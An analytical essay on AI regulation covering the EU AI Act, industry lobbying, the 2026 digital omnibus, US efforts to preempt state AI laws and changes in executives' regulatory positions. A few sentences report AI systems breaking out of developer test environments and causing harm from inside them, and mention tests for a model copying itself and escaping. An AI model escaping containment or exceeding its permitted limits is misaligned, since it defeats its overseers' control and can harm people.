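Since August 2025, a company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

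The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. They must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

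The European threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as assumed earlier for that bill, reaching the European threshold costs about $10 million. If chips improve at the rate assumed there, the cost would fall to about $2.5 million in five years. Smaller European developers therefore had some reason to worry, although the Commission can change the threshold and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

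But the Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. So OpenAI has the same duties in Europe as France's Mistral. Mistral could still suffer more because it is smaller or makes more of its sales in Europe. Anyone who said the Act would make Europe dependent on America needed to show that this difference was large.

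### OpenAI's white paper and Altman's warning

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI objected to wording that could have made all its general-purpose systems high-risk by default. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

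OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates to its systems without waiting for officials to assess each change. This is a good risk-risk argument, because a long assessment could leave a dangerous fault in place. OpenAI's case against the high-risk label was weaker, because it relied largely on the company's description of its own safeguards, which it called "industry-leading".

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording and gave "foundation models", the large models that other products are built on, a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to determine. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but refused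 to accept them as a legal minimum. That is a fair challenge to the company's position on the high-risk label, but OpenAI did accept a duty to label AI-generated content and told TIME that it supported the separate category for foundation models.

Sam Altman made the dispute public in London on 24 May 2023, when he said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. According to TIME, he was concerned about the high-risk label. He did not identify a requirement that OpenAI could not meet.

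Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called Altman's warning that OpenAI might leave Europe attempted "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that systems unable to meet basic safety and transparency requirements were not fit for the European market (The Decoder, 2023). Two days after his warning, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", which DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called a U-turn. The final Act did not make general-purpose models high-risk by default, so nobody knows whether he would have acted on the warning.

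### The letter from 150 executives

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives published an open letter against Parliament's version of the AI Act. Mistral's three founders and Meta's Yann LeCun signed it, as did the heads of Renault and Siemens (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the signatories argued that heavy regulation of foundation models could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw, opening a "critical productivity gap" with the United States.

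The executives gave no figures for compliance costs and named no company that planned to move. They did not use or dispute the Commission's cost study, which was by then two years old. They also conflated dependence on foreign suppliers with lost productivity. If European developers left, Renault could still buy an American model and might be no less productive. It would fall behind only if the best models were unavailable in Europe or the Act made them costly to use there.

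They wrote that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI, and concluded that the law should state only broad principles. They were much more confident about the harm regulation would do, although they had no better evidence for it. But they did propose a milder alternative, with an expert regulator that could adapt the rules, and said that a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced".

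Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics, replied that without the Act the full burden of compliance would also fall on companies that build on or use AI, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. This is plausible for a start-up that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, because the start-up can't inspect the model's training data. Bennett gave no figures either. The law professor Georg Ringe told Shin that Google had "an armada of lawyers" and that start-ups would suffer most. He doubted that the letter would change the law.

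### Mistral and the push for self-regulation

Just over four months later, the companies nearly won a much larger change. At a meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' shift to pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which feared that too much regulation would leave them unable to compete.

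The three governments then proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct, but Euractiv (2023) reported that there would initially be no sanctions for breaking it. Developers would also publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe. The governments argued, in a passage quoted by TechInformed, that the risks came from applications of AI and not from the technology itself.

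This argument is reasonable for a model that marks exams, since the danger depends on what a school does with the marks. It works badly for a model that can help someone hack a hospital, because the developer can test for that ability before release, while hackers won't seek a regulator's approval for how they use it. The security failures at OpenAI in 2026 are further evidence against the argument, because the models involved caused harm from inside the company's test environments, before any customer had put them to use.

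*The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, by the digital policy group Open Future, described a milder option, with basic transparency duties for every foundation model and heavier ones only for models used at scale. Negotiators agreed on a version of this in December 2023, with computing power as the main test for the heavier duties.

Mistral's Cédric O, a former French minister, was the campaign's best-connected member. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that President Macron listened to him and that he was one of three people who initiated the executives' letter. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) also accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Act. Such access helps explain why governments listened, but it doesn't show whether the Act would have damaged Mistral.

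Mistral had argued partly that Europe needed its own AI developer. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Bertuzzi (2024) pointed out in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the talks overlapped with Mistral's lobbying, since Microsoft's president said they had taken "some months of work". The deal made Mistral a less convincing symbol of European independence, though a small developer may need an American partner however strict the law is.

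Mistral still attracted investors after the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The next month, it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Aleph Alpha had shifted away from competing on large language models in 2024. Its chief executive said that having a European model was no longer enough of a business.

### Draghi's report and the call to "stop the clock"

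Mario Draghi gave the campaign better evidence in his September 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness. He reported that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and that close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. He blamed regulation, fragmented markets and a shortage of risk capital. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology.

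These figures are evidence of a real weakness, but not of the AI Act's effects, because nearly all the models and every start-up counted predate it. The number of laws is as poor a measure of cost as OpenAI's count of American state bills. A year later Draghi made a more specific request, asking the EU to pause the Act's duties for high-risk systems until it better understood their drawbacks.

By then the Commission had begun to scale back its plans to regulate AI. In February 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Now Institute saw the withdrawal as part of a European drift towards deregulation. In March, Fortune (2025) reported complaints from European lawmakers that a draft code of practice for general-purpose models presented mandatory tests, such as those for large-scale discrimination, as "entirely voluntary".

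On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping and that companies still lacked guidance on how to comply. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

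The companies were right about the guidance. Under the Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to have complied. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, they missed that deadline and the next one, in August, and published the first standard only in October 2026. If the high-risk duties had started in August 2026 as planned, companies would have had no harmonised standard to follow.

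The code of practice, due by May 2025, was also late. Dawn reported its publication on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. The companies had a weaker case for delaying these duties by two years, since the Commission could not impose fines until a year after they took effect.

The industry also had far more money for the campaign than its critics had. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up 55% since 2021. The total covers lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act, and it would miss much of the influence of somebody like Cédric O, who could talk to the president.

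### Meta's refusal and the threats to withhold products

The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe.

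Kaplan did not say which measures went too far or how much delay they would cause. Google signed despite similar worries, which it described more precisely. It feared slower approvals, departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets. Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, because even a company that follows the code doesn't get the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would give it. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models. But Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign, and it had to find another way to show that it did.

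The table sets Meta's and Apple's earlier decisions to withhold products beside the other warnings.

| Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would leave if it could not comply with the AI Act (May 2023) | Altman withdrew the warning within two days, and OpenAI stayed |
| The Act could make companies move abroad and investors withdraw (June 2023) | Mistral stayed and raised €1.7 billion; nobody has measured the wider effect |
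| Apple would hold back AI features because of competition law (June 2024) | Carried out, then reversed in spring 2025 |
| Meta would withhold multimodal models, mainly because of privacy law (July 2024) | Carried out: the terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 denied rights to Europeans |

Two companies carried out threats to withhold a product from Europe, but neither was objecting mainly to the AI Act.

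### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed pausing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The proposal was part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes that Euronews (2025) described as a plan to simplify EU digital laws. The part on AI became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

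| Part of the Act | Before | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies must support learning, with no guaranteed level |
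| AI in machinery | Mostly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law, with equivalent requirements by August 2028 |
| Simplified quality management | Only the smallest companies | All small and medium-sized companies |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2026 |

Legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason. Siemens' complaint about overlapping rules also had some basis, and the change for machinery addressed it. Legislators accepted that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap.

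The companies did not get everything they asked for. The omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in force, as the law firm Steptoe notes. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to investigate some AI systems and impose daily penalties, according to the National Law Review. Legislators shortened the Commission's proposed delay for marking AI-generated content by two months, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

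The delay postpones protections that the European Commission considers necessary. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission says that people often can't find out why an AI system turned them down for a job or a benefit, and that existing laws don't protect them well enough. Under the Act, a company may keep selling a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties began, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. That is hard to reconcile with legislators' claim that their changes would not reduce the level of protection. The legislators did not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how much money it would save.

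Civil society groups defended the original law in an open letter, Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*. Some critics of the Act were also dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called them more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

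The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, with the new dates serving only as the latest possible start. Parliament and the national governments fixed the dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

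## The push to block US state AI laws in 2025

While European companies argued over a single AI law for 27 countries, the United States had no federal equivalent, so state legislators wrote their own laws. In 2025, much of the AI industry asked the federal government to stop them.

The industry called the differing state laws a "patchwork". It argued that a company selling software nationwide has to find out what each state requires, adapt its products and paperwork, and keep up as the laws change. Because much of this cost is fixed, the industry said, small companies suffer most, and if the burden slows enough developers down, the country loses ground to China. OpenAI made this case in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and President Trump repeated it in an executive order that December.

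### One national standard, or none

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs $1 million. If none of that work can be reused in other states, 50 such laws cost $50 million. If 90% of it can be reused, each further law adds $100,000, so three laws cost $1.2 million and 50 cost $5.9 million. If one law is simply stricter than the others, a company can often follow it everywhere. Laws that contradict each other or define the same terms differently cost more to comply with, because lawyers then have to analyse every product state by state.

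A single national standard, strict or lenient, would remove the duplicate work. Blocking the state laws without replacing them would also save companies the first $1 million, but the public would lose whatever protection the laws gave. The patchwork argument supports a national standard but gives no reason to prefer blocking state laws without a replacement. Opponents of all AI rules can point out that ordinary fraud and negligence laws still apply, but that is an argument against any AI law, including a national one.

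A national standard also has a drawback. It can end the patchwork of state laws only if it stops states from going further, so if Congress writes a bad standard, no state can try a better one.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 215 votes to 214. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It contained no federal rules to replace them.

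The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Bellan (2025) reported in *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* that Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen also supported it.

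Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times on 5 June, Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and warned that it would stop states from acting while the country had no national policy to fall back on. He accepted the case for uniform rules, but wanted them to come from a federal transparency standard, which could then override state laws.

The other opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Colorado had passed the country's broadest AI law, but its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium while his attorney general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

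Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass by a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition for extra federal broadband money. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their states' AI laws and now also objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, worried about the effect on child safety and privacy laws, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

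That vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others, but did not mention the Republican governors. But his need to compromise with Blackburn suggests that he was short of votes in his own party.

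Three weeks later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. It promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not define "prudent".

In November Trump urged Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill or a separate one, saying that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" if it did. Republican leaders left the proposal out of the defence bill in early December. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state legislators, parents, faith leaders and unions for the outcome, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

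Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal a state law, so he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws. States with listed laws would lose part of their remaining broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national standard for Congress, but not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI.

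| Date | Proposal | Federal rules offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | None |
| June 2025 | The same ban as a condition for broadband money, later cut to five years with exemptions | None |
| July 2025 | Less AI-related funding for states with burdensome rules | None |
| November 2025 | A block on state laws in the defence bill | A federal standard that Trump did not spell out |
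| December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | A request for a draft law, and an inquiry into a federal disclosure standard |
| June 2026 | Three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft that overrides state laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

Throughout 2025, companies that asked for one national standard supported measures that did not contain one. They may have hoped Congress would write it afterwards, but a ban on state laws would have removed the industry's most pressing reason to want a federal law. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that policy experts consistently criticized the moratorium for undermining states' efforts to protect people when there was no overarching federal law.

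### How many laws bound frontier developers

In his order, Trump wrote that regulation by the states "by definition" creates "50 different regulatory regimes". It need not, because states can copy each other's laws or pass none. He did not estimate how much differing state laws cost.

OpenAI had counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures later counted about 100 AI measures adopted or enacted that year, so at most about one bill in eight succeeded. The true share was lower because legislators kept introducing bills after March. Most of the successful measures dealt with particular uses of AI, such as faked images or government services. Only two laws enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. Frontier developers also had to follow some other state laws, including a California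 law on disclosing training data.

The RAISE Act could have made the patchwork of state laws worse. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it the week after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53.

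According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the RAISE Act has the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act also requires large developers to file information about their ownership, and its maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, three times California's.

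A developer can write one framework for both states and always meet the shorter deadline. The ownership filing adds a trivial amount of work for the large companies that have to do it. The patchwork argument is therefore very weak for these two laws, but it would become stronger if states kept adding different duties. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a third frontier law, SB 315, which, unlike the other two, requires independent audits.

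### What Colorado's law would have cost

The argument is much stronger for laws on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act, which Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. Developers and the organizations using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most organizations using them also had to assess each system's effects and notify the people it was used to evaluate. The law exempted those with fewer than 50 employees from some of this work, but it still applied to thousands of ordinary businesses. When Polis signed it, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime".

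The best-known estimate of the law's cost comes from the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that promotes free enterprise. Its August 2025 study, *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), projected the effects on Colorado's economy. According to Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main finding was that the law would lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output by 2030.

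Compliance work accounts for little of that. When the Common Sense Institute (2025) considered only the cost of meeting the rules on AI in personnel decisions, it estimated a loss of 1,480 jobs and $171 million in output, about 2.4% of the total lost output. According to Crenshaw, the institute also projected that the law would lower productivity in Colorado by 1%. Colorado's economy produces roughly $550 billion a year, so a 1% fall would cost about $5.5 billion, most of the $7 billion. The $7 billion estimate therefore depends mainly on the 1% projection, and a law that mostly required notices and assessments would have to deter a great deal of useful AI to lower productivity that much.

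The Chamber, which lobbies for business, extended the estimate to the whole country. If similar rules slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, the loss could be 92,000 jobs. If they instead lowered productivity by 1%, the loss could be 713,000 jobs, nearly eight times as many, and $53.7 billion of output.

The estimates are also inconsistent. Colorado has slightly less than 2% of the American economy, so if every state lost the same share of its economy, the national loss would be around $370 billion, seven times the Chamber's figure. This may be because a company moving from Denver to Salt Lake City counts as a loss for Colorado but not for the country. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, estimated that similar rules there would cost $38 billion, 70% of the Chamber's national total, though Florida has only about 6% of the economy. Those two figures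 are incompatible unless the Florida estimate covers many more years.

All three organizations favour lighter regulation or represent businesses that would pay the costs of regulation. Their figures also leave out the law's intended benefits, such as a job going to an applicant whom a faulty program would have rejected if nobody had tested it.

Nobody can compare these projections with actual costs because the law never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before the new starting date. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article reprinted by the state's chamber of commerce, cites a report in which the Colorado Chamber Foundation said the law had already helped to start a "tech-exodus". Companies may well have reconsidered investments because they expected the law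 to take effect. But it covered anyone doing business in Colorado, so a company that moved its offices and kept its Colorado customers would still have had to comply.

The replacement law is milder. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. From January 2027, an organization that uses AI in an important decision must tell the people affected beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the organization must explain AI's role within 30 days, and they can ask for corrections to their data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organization 60 days to fix the violation.

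Opponents were right that the first version of Colorado's AI law was too burdensome for the state's own leaders to defend. But Colorado corrected the law before any business had to comply, and it applied in no other state, which is an argument for letting states experiment.

### The challenges in court

Federal pressure played some part in Colorado's retreat. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the original law, arguing that it unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's views into their products, and the Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI. According to LexBlog, the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement because legislators were already rewriting the law. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the resulting order of 27 April as blocking the state from enforcing the law, but it was not a ruling on the merits. Governor Polis had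 asked for revisions on the day he signed the law, 19 months before Trump's executive order, and LexBlog attributes most of the change to business pressure and the governor's working group.

Trump had attacked the Colorado law in his order, writing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. The concern is real, because a lender whose program accurately predicts who will repay a loan, but rejects one group more often, might make the program less accurate to even out the results. But Trump gave no example of this happening, and a program that ranks job applicants usually makes a judgement that nobody can call true or false.

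He gave the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws of this kind. The agency published a proposal months after that deadline. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the Colorado law it singled out had already been repealed. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, reads the proposal as suggesting that federal law may override the milder replacement too. A policy statement doesn't bind the courts, so for now the proposal mainly adds to the uncertainty for businesses that the order was supposed to reduce.

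In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Even if the child safety exemption in Trump's order covered such a ban, it would not have stopped the department, because it limits only what his advisers may propose to Congress and does not limit lawsuits.

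### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and sell AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Senator Blackburn had already proposed combining federal rules with preemption in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

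For frontier developers, the draft would be stricter in some ways than SB 53, which requires no audits, so it would actually replace several standards with one. It would still be hard to apply. If a state requires chatbots to be safe for children, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating the chatbot's use or the model's development. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

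On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and reporting duties that depend on a developer's size. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, the sponsors still promised to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but one of them, Erin Houchin, also cited the AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bipartisan bill introduced that month, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm.

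By September, the federal rules proposed in exchange for preemption had become stricter again. Senate negotiators were considering overriding state laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. SB 53 contains no general duty of care, so companies that had complained about state laws could end up with a stricter federal rule.

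Some state officials also wanted federal AI rules. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

Despite agreement on having a national standard for frontier AI, Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. It had not passed a general ban on state AI laws either, and SB 53 remained in force. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. After November's elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected members of the new Congress to want heavier rules and Trump's veto to keep them light. Trahan published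 a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

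## How company leaders' positions on regulation changed

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous". Critics cite the two statements as evidence that his 2023 proposal was insincere. In September 2026 senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models that resembles the one he had proposed in 2023.

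People can change their position on a restriction for good reasons. They may learn that it reduces the target risk less than they thought (a smaller ΔT), or that it does more harm or delays more benefits (a larger ΔC or B). Judging a leader's change of position therefore requires knowing whether the earlier and later statements concern the same policy and what reason the leader gave.

### Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

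At the hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed three, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The first was a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. The second was a set of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. The third was independent audits.

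Altman supported a new agency, but Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him that day, opposed one even when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her.

But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman said it was for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also more cautious, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements". The difference is large because a government can refuse a licence, while registration may only require a company to report what it is doing.

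Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman a leading question. Cruz first said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although only the governor's veto had stopped it. He then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

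Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduces the exchange between Cruz and Altman by saying that Altman had rejected proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release. That description is too broad, because Cruz asked about needing permission to release a model, and a company can be required to test its own model without needing anyone's permission to release it.

| | Altman's proposal, 2023 | Cruz's question, 2025 |
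|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new agency | The government |
| Which models | Those above a capability threshold, mainly future ones | "AI", with no threshold |
| Before release | Pass set tests and hold a licence | Obtain approval |
| How strict | Not specified | "Heavy-handed" |

A licence that depends on passing tests is a form of prior approval, so Altman's 2025 answer contradicted his 2023 proposal if it covered the most capable models. There was no contradiction if he meant only that the government should not approve every AI product, because he had never proposed that it should. He didn't say which he meant, and he didn't restate his 2023 proposal.

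His reasons don't explain why a dangerous model should not have to pass a test. He said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and warned against rules that would restrict training data or the building of infrastructure. He also said he was nervous about the government setting standards too early.

Altman's other answers that day are better evidence that his position had changed. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set AI standards. The three other witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could help. He still agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. He also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, but that as he learned how the world works, he had become "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far".

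The condition Altman had given Hirono makes the change harder to defend. In his written statement for the 2025 hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office and accepted that it would create new risks. By his 2023 reasoning, this made a licence more urgent, but he asked for more infrastructure and an American-led version of AI, and proposed no safety rules.

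### The leaders who moved and those who did not

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reversed himself more plainly than Altman. In May 2023 Microsoft published a plan under which a new agency would license highly capable models and the data centres that run them, and that September Smith defended licensing before the Senate. At a 2025 hearing with Altman, he agreed with him and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", because they would slow innovation. But at the end of the hearing he said that the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He may have been distinguishing a review from an approval, but he did not explain the difference. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor, and the two companies decided jointly whether some models were safe to deploy, so their changes of position are not independent evidence.

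Dario Amodei also came to ask for less regulation. In July 2023 he told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, including some by outsiders, before the public could use them. By June 2025 he was asking for a federal transparency standard that would require companies to disclose their safety tests but not to pass any. In his January 2026 essay he argued for starting with milder rules because badly aimed laws do collateral damage, and said stricter ones could follow as evidence of danger accumulated. Throughout this period he still supported new legal duties for his own company.

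Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his position little. In 2023 he compared the risks of AI to climate change and suggested international bodies modelled on those for climate science and atomic energy, and he was still suggesting them in 2025. Google had never shared Altman's enthusiasm for a new agency. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should handle AI with guidance from NIST. In March 2025 it told the White House that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as Platformer reported. Hassabis's support for international bodies and Google's resistance to liability in the United States are not strictly inconsistent, but Google's request would have taken effect much sooner.

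Mark Zuckerberg's position hardly changed either. Meta had resisted restrictions on open models from the start, and when it temporarily kept a new model closed in 2026, it did not change what it asked of governments. Meta did favor some government intervention. In March 2025 it asked Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted work was fair use.

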